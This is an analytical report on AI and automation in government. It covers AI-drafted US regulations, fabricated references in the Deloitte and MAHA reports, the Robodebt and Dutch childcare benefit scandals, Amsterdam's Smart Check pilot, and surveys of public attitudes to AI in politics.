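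The number of drafts that arrive at once matters more than the speed that worried many readers, 20 minutes per draft. Suppose the justification for a rule contains 400 claims about facts, studies and court cases, and checking each takes ten minutes. One lawyer would need about 67 hours to check them all, well within 30 days. If the software produces ten such drafts and the office has two lawyers, each lawyer would have about 333 hours of checking, or more than eight working weeks. The department had lost more than 100 lawyers since Trump's return to office, out of a net loss of nearly 4,000 employees.

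Even 333 hours of review would cover only what the drafts contain. The department lost the airbag case over an option it had left out, and a proofreader is unlikely to notice that kind of omission. Ascher (2026) points out in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that a lawyer can check whether a rule fits one particular court decision, but to check a model's claim that it fits all relevant decisions, she would have to do the research herself. Ascher advises agencies not to use an LLM where checking its answer takes as much work as finding the answer themselves, and to generate no more text than they have time to review.

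Skerry (2026) goes further in *Don't Believe the Hype*: she expects that properly checking AI's work would probably take longer than having experts assemble the evidence in the first place. She wrote it for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes any use of AI in making rules. She offers no measurements, and whether she is right surely depends on the task. Looking up a citation takes a minute, while finding out which studies are missing can take weeks.

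Skerry also objects that writing a rule involves moral choices, such as how much clean air is worth when nobody can put a price on it. That is a good reason for officials to settle such questions before they ask for a draft, but a weaker reason to forbid software from writing up their decisions.

### Whether any AI-drafted rule has appeared

An employee briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). As of January 2026, the FAA had not published it. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists at least six proposals from July to mid-September 2026, including ones on medical kits on airliners and health standards for people with diabetes. The list gives titles and dates but doesn't show how officials wrote the proposals. The rule ProPublica heard about may be among them, or it may still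 be unpublished.

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, considers it certain that American agencies now use AI to write regulations. In the abstract of a forthcoming article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), she argues that agencies don't acknowledge using it in specific rules and that AI text can pass undetected. Courts also presume that officials did their work properly unless somebody shows otherwise, so an airline that suspects nobody thought about a rule before signing it would need evidence that only the agency holds.

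No rule that an agency admits to having drafted with AI appears to have faced a court challenge. This is weak evidence of the drafts' quality, since opponents don't know which rules to examine. They can still attack the published text, and a safety rule that relies on an invented study is vulnerable whoever wrote it. Dooling's gap therefore matters most when the published reasons look sound but no official considered them.

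Some groups are trying to obtain the missing information. Student Defense, which represents students in legal disputes, asked the Department of Education in July 2025 for records showing whether and how it used AI to analyse public comments, and sued that October. Another legal group, Democracy Forward, brought a case about AI in rulemaking. The law firm Mintz (2025) wrote that the case exposed a tension in the government's AI plan, which promotes rapid adoption but puts little emphasis on transparency.

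Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that several agencies are using or testing AI in rulemaking, mainly to manage public comments. Former federal officials warned that courts might overturn actions that relied on AI, though this is a forecast rather than a count of cases.

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) now has a written AI policy that requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used in a final action document. On paper, this is a higher standard than the one staff heard about in December. The policy is dated 26 August 2026, but its effective date still reads "JULY XX", so it is unclear when it took effect.

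Under the same policy, the department deletes prompts and outputs after seven days, and staff must first copy any official records into a proper archive. The FAA gave the public roughly one to two months to comment on its recent proposals, so an exchange with Gemini could disappear before the comment period ends unless someone decided to keep it in the first week. A court could then read the published reasons but not check whether an official had them in mind before the software wrote them down.

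### Finding rules to repeal

In July 2025 the *Washington Post* published details of a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led in early 2025. The presentation proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The software would identify rules that no statute required and draft the documents for repealing them, which government lawyers would then edit. The White House replied that it had not approved any single plan.

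The *Post* reported that the housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. A department employee said the tool had made several errors, including false claims that the original drafters had misread the law. The employee's account does not show how many of the 1,083 decisions were wrong.

The tool's criterion may have mattered more than its accuracy. Congress often tells an agency to keep people safe and lets the agency work out the details, so a useful rule may not be one that any statute specifically requires. Even a perfectly accurate tool that looked for rules without a specific legal mandate would flag a fire-safety standard that saves lives. People chose that criterion, just as a jobcentre chooses whether to count closed cases or lasting jobs.

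Most federal regulations were still in force when the January 2026 deadline passed. The idea has lasted beyond it. Ascher notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify rules to rescind and draft regulatory documents.

DOGE's use of ChatGPT to review grants reached a court. In 2025, two DOGE staff gave the chatbot descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal body that funds research, museums and films. They asked whether each grant related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). ChatGPT flagged grants for a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" experience and for a study of the plastics industry's influence on local policy. DOGE adopted its answers wholesale and ended more than 1,400 grants, according to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026).

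In May 2026 a federal court found the cuts unconstitutional. The government had argued that the exchange with ChatGPT only provided context for decisions that people made. The court answered that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the replies, so the classifications were the government's own.

The ruling is good for accountability because an American court has now refused to let officials use a chatbot to avoid responsibility for their decisions. Albania's Constitutional Court did much the same in general terms when it dealt with Diella. AI even made the American case easier to prove, because the chat explicitly recorded that DOGE had targeted grants for mentioning a particular race or sex, a motive officials rarely write down. But the ruling concerns grants and the constitution, and doesn't settle how much of a regulation a human must write. It also depended on someone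 having kept the chat record for more than a week.

### Virginia's statewide order

In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered every state agency to use AI review software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year, as part of an effort to cut regulation by a third. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that the software gathers statutes, regulations and court decisions, looks for rules the state could simplify, and can propose new wording with citations. The company says the federal Department of Education also uses its tools.

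McQue's article gives the target but no measured results. Even reaching the target would reveal little about Vulcan, because by the governor's count, agencies had already removed more than a quarter of their regulatory requirements before the order. That left at most about eight percentage points to cut.

In a count of deleted requirements, a form that nobody reads also counts the same as a safety inspection. To find out what the software contributes, Virginia could have specialists review 200 randomly chosen deletions suggested by the software and 200 suggested by ordinary staff. The specialists would decide which deletions would remove a real protection, without knowing who or what had suggested them.

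### References that did not exist

Two official reports published in 2025 listed their sources, which gave readers a rare chance to catch errors. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote one for Australia's employment department, about an automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The other, on chronic disease in American children, came from the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) commission, chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

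| | Deloitte report, Australia | MAHA report, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the errors | Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney | Reporters at NOTUS, a news site in Washington |
| Time from publication to exposure | Several weeks | One week |
| Was AI involved? | Confirmed: the corrected report disclosed the use of GPT-4o | Inferred: the government did not confirm it |
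| Who answered for it | Deloitte, which repaid the last instalment of its fee | No named official; a spokeswoman blamed formatting |
| Effect on the conclusions | None: the recommendations stayed the same | None: the health department said the substance stood |

Deloitte's contract was worth about A$440,000. Rudge became suspicious when he saw a book he had never heard of attributed to a colleague. The report also attributed an invented quotation to a judgment about Robodebt. A corrected version appeared in October 2025, about three months after the original, and dropped 14 of the 141 sources. Deloitte didn't say that AI had caused the errors, though invented books and quotations are a typical LLM fault.

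Rudge noticed that in some places the new version replaced one false reference with several real ones. He concluded that the original claim had never been based on any particular source. This is more serious than a wrong footnote, because a reference should show where a claim came from, and one that a consultant finds afterwards shows only that someone agrees with it. The recommendations may still be right, because Deloitte also examined how the system worked, but a jobseeker who lost money under that system has less reason to trust them.

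The MAHA report had more than 500 references, and NOTUS found at least seven to papers that didn't exist. One listed a real epidemiologist, Katherine Keyes, as an author, but she said she hadn't written it. The *Washington Post* found that some web addresses in the report contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds. This is strong evidence that somebody used ChatGPT to look for sources, but it doesn't show that AI wrote the report's arguments, most of which Kennedy had been making for years.

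The health department replaced the false references, and the government published its strategy for children's health that September. In both countries, Rudge and the reporters got the text corrected by asking questions and publishing what they found, but they couldn't make anyone reconsider the policy. The judge in the humanities case had that power, and the cuts did not stand.

An invented book is also the easiest kind of error to catch, since anyone can look for it in a library catalogue. When an LLM summarises a real study wrongly, someone has to read the study to find the mistake. The known cases are therefore probably a poor guide to the other errors in official reports, and they can't show whether such reports contained fewer errors before AI.

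### Drafting with AI and careful review

People make costly drafting mistakes even without AI. In January 2026 Estonian officials discovered that a badly worded amendment had accidentally exempted online casinos from a gambling tax. AI has reportedly caught errors in legal drafts in Estonia, but a ministry also needs to know about false alarms, which the software may raise too. Checking them can take little time. If the software flags 50 passages, a lawyer spends six minutes on each, and only two contain a real mistake, the ministry has used five hours of her time to avoid two faulty provisions.

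Software used this way can do little harm, because a person has already written the law and can ignore the software's warnings. The main risk is that drafters become careless because they expect the software to find their mistakes.

New Zealand's trials have combined AI drafting with careful human review, as Ascher recommends. Such trials can show how well the software works alongside attentive specialists, but not what will happen when those specialists have twenty other drafts waiting.

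AI may also bring useful ideas into the process earlier. Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, told McQue that she used LLMs to study how other states protect the personal data they hold. This led her to a California law, then to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and to a bill of her own. State legislators like her often have no paid staff, so she might not have done the research without the software. She also runs what she develops by another person.

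Skerry, who opposes AI in rulemaking, says that the US Food and Drug Administration used an older kind of AI in 2016 to process reports of bad reactions to medicines, and that it found links nobody had noticed before. There were too many reports for anyone to read, so patients benefit from the system if such links are real.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write much legislation and that AI might improve on some of them. Senior staff and legislators then revise those drafts. Calo's comparison works for the DOT only if someone there has time to revise what the AI writes. Calo also worries that models trained on existing laws will make new laws more like old ones, which would be a handicap when new needs arise.

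Ascher suggests some easy precautions. Officials can put the same question to an LLM several times, since differences between the answers reveal uncertainty. They can also give reviewers the prompts along with the draft, which would help against flattery. A reviewer who sees that a colleague asked for "reasons why this rule can be repealed" will read a confident memo differently from one who sees only the memo.

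### Haste and the tool

Zerzan's preference for quick, "good enough" rules did not come from software. A department in a hurry could also copy an old rule or hire a contractor, and Dooling notes that agencies were already using contractors to write rules. The president gave the MAHA commission only 100 days. If DOT rules get worse, the cause could be Gemini, the 30-day target or the loss of 100 lawyers.

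The software still matters, because staffing used to limit how many careless rules an agency could produce. Forty such rules required enough people to write them, and some of those people might have objected or noticed a problem while writing. Gemini removes most of that work, so a leader who already wanted to cut corners can now do so on many more rules. A leader who wants careful rules can use the hours saved on drafting to read the studies.

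Political haste explains Deloitte's case less well. The department commissioned the review in December 2024, about seven months before it appeared, and a large consulting firm had the resources to look up 141 references. The poor checking was Deloitte's own failure, but the department that paid for the report also missed the false references.

An agency could separately measure the effects of using an LLM and of a short deadline. It could assign the same rule to several teams, let half of them use an LLM, and give half of each group 30 days and the other half six months. Outside specialists would count the errors and missing options in each draft without knowing how the team had worked. If the slow teams did equally well with or without the LLM, and the fast teams did badly either way, the agency should drop the 30-day deadline and keep using the LLM.

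## Case reports: large harms from automated welfare decisions

Welfare offices automated decisions on a large scale before modern LLMs existed, and in Australia and the Netherlands the results became national scandals. Inquiries in both countries obtained internal files and questioned ministers, so the public record of these failures is unusually detailed. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, used a formula simple enough to work out on paper. The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to select claims for its staff to examine.

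### How Robodebt turned a year's pay into a debt

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's income. The tax office had figures from employers that could cover a whole year. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the two records. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a campaign group's selection of passages from the official inquiry, describes the procedure:

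1. Software compared the employer's figure with what the person had declared.
2. If the two differed, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or accepted the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period.
4. Wherever the average was too high for the benefit paid, the software recorded an overpayment, to which the department could add a 10% penalty.
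5. The department took the money out of current benefits, or made former recipients repay it, if necessary through debt collectors or their tax refunds.

The third step caused most of the trouble. An illustrative benefit pays 500 a fortnight and falls by half of any income above 300:

benefit = 500 − 0.5 × (income − 300), but never more than 500 or less than 0

A woman earns 2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and earns nothing. She correctly draws 500 in benefits in each of the 13 jobless fortnights, so she owes nothing. But averaging treats her income as 1,000 in every fortnight of the year, which would have entitled her to only 150. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of 350 × 13 = 4,550, or 70% of the benefits she received. With the penalty, the bill comes to just over 5,000.

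| Earnings | Benefit drawn | Real overpayment | Overpayment according to averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 every fortnight | 150 every fortnight | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing | 500 in the 13 jobless fortnights | 0 | 4,550 |
| 600 every second fortnight, none of it reported | 500 every fortnight | 1,950 | 0 |

The formula gives the correct result for steady earners. It produces a false debt for the woman who lost her job, and it misses the real debt of someone who hid casual work. If the woman's employer had recorded the exact dates of her job, averaging would have put her pay in the right half of the year, but employers did not always record dates accurately.

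Before Robodebt, Human Services used averaging only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Its compliance officers looked at each file and could ask employers for information. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier that nobody had told them to keep.

### What officials knew before it started

Staff at Human Services conceived the scheme, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which quotes the inquiry's overview. In February 2015 they put it to ministers Marise Payne and Scott Morrison, who was then social services minister and later became prime minister. It was part of a package of measures that officials expected to save A$1.7 billion.

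Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, then told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that he knew averaging would be central to it and that he meant to mislead them.

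The proposal that reached the cabinet's spending committee in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The anti-corruption commission was not satisfied that Withnell meant to mislead the committee too, because colleagues might by then have persuaded him that the scheme needed no new law.

Catherine Holmes, the judge who led the Royal Commission, also blamed Morrison. Region, a news site, quotes her finding that he "allowed cabinet to be misled" because he never asked why Social Services had stopped insisting on new legislation. The anti-corruption commission cleared him of corruption and attributed his failure to spot the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal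 Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) treats this as a rejection of Holmes's findings. The two bodies were partly judging different things, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

Officials had another warning in 2015, when a pilot's results implied that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably wrong because they relied on averaging. Holmes found that managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved. A false debt therefore improved both figures, at least until someone successfully challenged it.

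### Complaints that reached the top

By early 2017, recipients were complaining loudly and publicly. They described letters without a phone number or a proper explanation, according to Economic Justice Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department could also act without a person's cooperation. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account in 2017 without warning, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026). The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money, and found that none of these deaths led either department to review the whole scheme.

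Staff complained as well. In January 2017 a long-serving employee told a journalist that colleagues had warned of false debts. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, dictated a reply to the journalist less than 15 minutes after he heard of the employee's account, but it didn't address the false debts. According to a summary of whistleblower claims, the system made five kinds of error, including counting the same income twice, and staff were not allowed to check its results against evidence that people had already supplied.

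The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened an inquiry that year and asked Social Services for its legal advice. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, left the 2014 advice out of the first reply. In the second, she claimed that the advice concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since changed how it would use averaging. The anti-corruption commission found that she knew these statements were misleading. When the Ombudsman raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, officials answered that averaging was the best evidence available and applied only to people who had failed to supply their own.

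A tribunal also ruled against averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued. The tribunal's first-level decisions were not normally public, so one recipient's win did little to help others. In Bovens's terms, the tribunal could judge the department's conduct one case at a time, but no wider consequence followed.

Deanna Amato's challenge in the Federal Court had a much larger effect. In November 2019, about five years after the crucial legal question arose, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped using averaging as the only basis for a debt.

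### Refunds, settlements and two findings of corruption

The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Prime Minister Morrison apologised in June 2020. An earlier call for an inquiry, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the department had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against 433,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the government that succeeded Morrison's, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The difference probably depends on whether the count covers only people who received a debt or everyone the scheme affected.

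In November 2020 the government settled a class action for A$112 million, on top of the refunds, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The description of the podcast *Rick Morton unpacks the NACC robodebt report* puts compensation at A$2.4 billion. Refunds and the two settlements total about A$1.3 billion, so the higher figure probably includes debts that the government cancelled before people paid them.

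Sanctions have been much lighter. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken its code of conduct. The Royal Commission had separately referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The latter's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, based on an investigation with more than 40 witnesses, reports serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson and none by the other four, including Morrison. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) notes that Withnell and Wilson had both retired by then.

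The anti-corruption commission decided not to refer either of them for prosecution. Under its own law, prosecutors can't use what witnesses tell the commission as criminal evidence against them, and without those answers the commission saw no way to prove the offences beyond reasonable doubt. The public learned that Withnell had always known about the averaging partly because he said so where his answer couldn't be used to convict him. Accountability includes both explanation and punishment, and here the rule that helped investigators get an explanation made punishment harder.

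### Whether automation shielded the cabinet

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu cites Robodebt as evidence for the theory that intermediaries can take over a ruler's power. Niu argues that the automated system kept the cabinet from seeing how the policy worked in practice and how people were suffering, until the scale of the suffering forced a Royal Commission. Niu adds that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner.

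The inquiry's findings contradict most of this. In March 2015, before the online system existed, the cabinet committee received a misleading proposal written by officials. In 2016 managers told their minister about record numbers of reviews but left out the problems that staff had reported. By 2017 newspapers had reported the complaints widely, so cabinet members could learn of them without relying on the software. The Royal Commission found that Tudge knew the scheme was sending out inaccurate debt notices, though one minister's knowledge doesn't prove what the whole cabinet understood.

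Niu also gives the final events in the wrong order. The Federal Court case stopped the use of averaging in 2019, and the Royal Commission began in 2022, after a change of government.

Robodebt's automation made mistakes in individual cases harder to correct. The scheme was designed to keep human involvement in the department to a minimum, so fewer officers would look at a file and see that a recipient had been out of work. People had to find payslips, complain or appeal to correct mistakes that an officer might once have caught in a phone call. But it was officials who withheld the legal advice from the Ombudsman and the staff's concerns from the minister.

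### How much of Robodebt was the automation

The number of people with false debts depended on three quantities:

false debts = share of reviews that produce one × reviews per year × years until somebody stops it

The averaging rule caused the harm in the first case. A clerk applying it by hand would have produced the same false debt of 4,550 for the woman in the example. Software that requested payslips, and took no further action until a person or an employer supplied them, would have produced far fewer false debts.

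Automation mattered most for the second. Human Services had previously reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files for each year of income, while Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 mismatches from three years. At the old pace, that would have taken about 43 years. The department also assumed that so many mismatches must mean a lot of recoverable money, although a mismatch didn't prove an overpayment and officers had probably already reviewed the most promising files.

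If the Department of Social Services had given the Ombudsman its legal advice in early 2017, the Robodebt scheme might have ended more than two years sooner. The demand for savings gave officials a motive to start the scheme and to defend it. The scheme also drew support from a belief that welfare fraud was common, although evidence before the Royal Commission showed that the level of fraud was tiny, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

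Because these quantities multiply, nobody can sensibly attribute, say, 40% of the harm to the software and 60% to officials. Removing any of the three causes would have prevented most of it. But some were easier to foresee than others. Human Services had alarming results from its own pilot, lawyers at Social Services had advised in 2014 that the plan needed a change in the law, and no unexpected behaviour by the software explains what happened.

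### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, working parents can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance based on estimates and settles the difference later. In 2013 Dutch media exposed gangs that had used Bulgarians to claim benefits fraudulently, and politicians demanded tougher checks. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the authority had to fund these checks from the money it recovered. This gave officials a financial reason to find debts, as in Australia.

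That year the authority began using a risk-scoring model trained on its staff's earlier decisions. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being shown why the scores were high. An official who doesn't know whether a score is high because of a missing document or the claimant's background can hardly correct for it when the reason is bad.

The Dutch data protection authority published its investigation into the use of nationality in July 2020. One of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Entitlement depended on lawful residence, which officials could have checked instead. The authority found the practice unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held records of a second nationality for 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years before. Niu describes dual nationality as one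 of the model's variables, but the data protection authority found that the model used the simpler distinction between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

Officials also discriminated without the model, by using nationality in their own searches for organised fraud. In one case, they looked up every applicant with Ghanaian nationality after a report about some of them. In December 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

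### The rule that demanded everything back

A high score led to a check, and the way the tax authority and the courts read the law made that check ruinous. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the authority could reclaim the entire allowance for the year.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 and the allowance covers 80%, or €9,600. She must pay the other €2,400 but has receipts for only €2,000. Under a proportionate rule, officials would subtract the missing €400 from her costs and recalculate the allowance as 80% of €11,600, or €9,280, so she would repay €320. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have had to repay the full €9,600, thirty times as much. Officials could also refuse her a normal repayment plan if they decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence.

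Parents who appealed often lost, because the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld the strict reading until October 2019. A fully informed human official who followed the case law would have sent this mother the same bill, so software made no difference to that part of the harm.

The tax authority also received warnings. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its lawyers, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families who had used the same childminding agency, and recommended compensation. A team of officials had stopped the families' allowances because they suspected the agency. So the families who first brought the scandal to light had come under suspicion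 through a human investigation rather than a high score.

### The cabinet's resignation and slow redress

A parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers in public and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised the cabinet, parliament and the administrative courts. The 2024 report of a second, broader inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), was similarly harsh about how the Dutch state had fought fraud.

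Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021. This was the strongest political sanction in either case, though a general election was only two months away. Rutte's party won the election, and he became prime minister again. Prosecutors also decided in January 2021 not to bring a criminal case against the tax authority.

Early estimates put the number of affected parents at around 26,000. By 2025 about 70,000 had applied for redress, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, and those with larger losses can ask for more. Many have waited years for an answer, because officials have to reconstruct what happened to each family from old and incomplete files. At the end of 2024 Palmen, whose memo had not been acted on, became the junior minister in charge of redress.

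A family that got into debt in 2014 may have lost a home or a marriage by the time compensation arrived. The Dutch state couldn't repair this damage through a standard process like the one it had used to demand repayment.

The model caused less of the harm than its fame suggests. If it had picked applications at random, it would not have singled out foreign nationals, but any parent with a missing receipt could still have lost a year's allowance. Under a proportionate law, the mother in the example would have owed €320, even though the model would still have been discriminatory. Officials could also have learned that citizens were innocent from the lawyer's memo and ombudsman's report they had, although Niu writes that the algorithm blinded the state to that innocence.

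### Smart Check, the model that Amsterdam dropped

While that scandal was still unfolding, Amsterdam tried to build a welfare fraud model that would avoid the same mistakes. The city gave MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw access to its work, which they described in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

The model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and flagged some for closer review. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The developers chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score, so caseworkers could see why the model had flagged an application. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications that had problems.

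Leaving out nationality wasn't enough. Other characteristics can reveal much the same information, and the model had learned from records of past investigations, which reflected whom caseworkers had suspected. In the first tests it wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The relevant measure is

wrongful flag rate = applicants flagged with nothing wrong / all applicants with nothing wrong

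If 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants have done nothing wrong, and the model flags 100 of the Dutch applicants and 200 of the foreign ones, its false positive rates are 10% and 20%. The developers narrowed the gap between the groups' rates by giving some training records more weight than others.

The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on welfare and their advocates. Its members opposed the model. They objected to treating people who ask for help as suspects, and weren't convinced that fraud was a big enough problem to justify it. This objection would apply even to a model that made equal numbers of mistakes about every group.

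Amsterdam went ahead with a pilot in 2023 on about 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November, after the city had spent about €500,000.

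Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because of the pilot's results, not because welfare recipients objected. If the model had performed well, the city might have introduced it against their advice. Even so, officials had decided beforehand what the model had to achieve, tested it on a limited number of real cases and accepted the results. Human Services also had a pilot with alarming results but expanded its scheme anyway.

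Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. They may be no fairer than the model, since it learned from their records. But the pilot showed that this particular software was no improvement, and that was enough reason to reject it.

### What scandals leave out

Robodebt and the Dutch scandal are famous because they went wrong, so they are a poor basis for judging automation in general. Suppose 500 agencies automate a benefit check, 300 of them with a savings target, and four of those 300 cause a disaster while none of the other 200 do. The target may have raised the risk, but 296 of the 300 agencies that had one avoided disaster. A researcher who studies only the four disasters will find a target in every one and may conclude that targets lead to disaster. The researcher would need to look at all 500 agencies to learn how often that happens and whether targets raise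 the risk.

The same objection applies to ignored warnings. Once a scheme has failed, investigators search its files for memos that predicted the failure. The files of a successful scheme might also contain warnings from a lawyer or caseworker that didn't come true. This doesn't excuse Withnell or Wilson, who misled people about advice they knew of. But a minister can't judge from two scandals how seriously to take the next warning.

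A harm also has to be large and concentrated before it leads to an inquiry. If a program underpays 300,000 tenants by €4 a month, together they lose €14.4 million a year, but probably none of them hires a lawyer. Other harms stay hidden because a country lacks the kind of courts and journalists that exposed these two cases. People who judge automation by its scandals will therefore overestimate how often it causes large harms, and may underestimate how often it makes small mistakes.

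The benefits of automation attract even less attention. Belgium matches government records to give many poorer households a cheaper energy tariff without an application. Some of them might never have heard of the discount or found the time to fill in a form. Robodebt also compared official records, but Belgium uses the results to give people a discount they are entitled to.

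## Surveys: what citizens think of AI in government

The best-known survey result on AI in government is that 51% of Europeans would give some of the seats in their parliament to an algorithm. It comes from *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), by the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain. The centre surveyed 2,769 adults in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion today.

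### The question behind the 51%

The survey asked how people would feel about having fewer members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm that would use their data "to maximise your interests". Someone who only wants a smaller parliament might approve. The wording also assumes that the algorithm would serve the person answering, which critics of AI in government doubt.

Respondents could be in favour or against, strongly or somewhat, but they couldn't answer "I don't know". A question in the same survey about whether Europe should side with the United States or China did allow that answer, and 41% of Europeans chose it. Only 16% were strongly in favour of the algorithm, and many of the 35% who were somewhat in favour may have had no firm opinion.

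The European figure matches a simple average of nine countries, in which Estonia counts as much as Germany. Weighting the countries by population lowers it to about 50%. Roughly 2,300 Europeans responded, which gives a margin of error of two points either way. Even in 2021, the survey did not show that a majority supported the idea.

The publicity left out these limits. IE University announced that one in two Europeans wanted to replace their members of parliament with robots, and The Next Web went further with *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI*. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019), the centre had found two years earlier that a quarter of 2,500 adults in seven countries would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results do not show that support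 doubled.

People were more cautious about their own affairs. Only 30% of Europeans in the 2021 survey would rather have AI than a human decide on their welfare payments, even after being told in the question that AI is often more accurate. So at least a fifth of respondents must have welcomed an algorithm in parliament but wanted a human to decide their own benefits.

### Distrust of politicians as an explanation

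Oscar Jonsson, the centre's academic director, linked the 51% to a decades-long decline in belief in democracy, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). The country results only partly fit this explanation, which implies that support should be highest where people trust politicians least. Support was higher in Spain (66%) and Italy (59%) than in Sweden (47%) and the Netherlands (44%), where trust in politics is usually higher. But it was lowest in the United Kingdom (31%), where voters are not known for admiring their politicians, and highest in China (75%), where people usually tell pollsters that they trust their government.

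Evidence from Germany also counts against a simple version of this explanation. The political scientist Pascal König used a representative online panel to study support for AI in three roles: running public administration, assisting political decisions and replacing political decision-making. People with populist views opposed AI in political decisions, even though they tend to believe that a political elite has betrayed ordinary citizens and so might be expected to welcome a replacement for politicians. They may distrust the engineers who build AI as much as they distrust politicians, or they may want politicians who listen to them rather than no politicians.

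Distrust better explains support for rule by experts. People who want experts to replace politicians are typically dissatisfied with politics, according to Vittori and Paulis (2024). Bertsou reports in *Technocratic attitudes in Europe and the US* that this support is stable among a significant group of citizens and that the Covid-19 pandemic mostly reinforced existing opinions. But her earlier work, which König cites, found that citizens want experts to design and carry out policies, not to make the final decision.

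People seem to set a similar limit for AI. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which more than 60% of participants said they would approve of a system that gave AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%. Politicians would still control most decisions under such a system, but AI could settle a close vote.

Parliament can question an expert who becomes finance minister, and the minister can be dismissed, but parliament can't question software in the same way. If a survey asks about experts and AI without specifying who answers for their mistakes, respondents have to guess. Bertsou and Zenklusen discuss this comparison in a forthcoming chapter, *Democracy and Technocracy in the Age of AI*. In their introduction to the book, *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) say the chapter encourages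 readers to consider how democracies can use AI without weakening citizens' voice, responsibility and public control.

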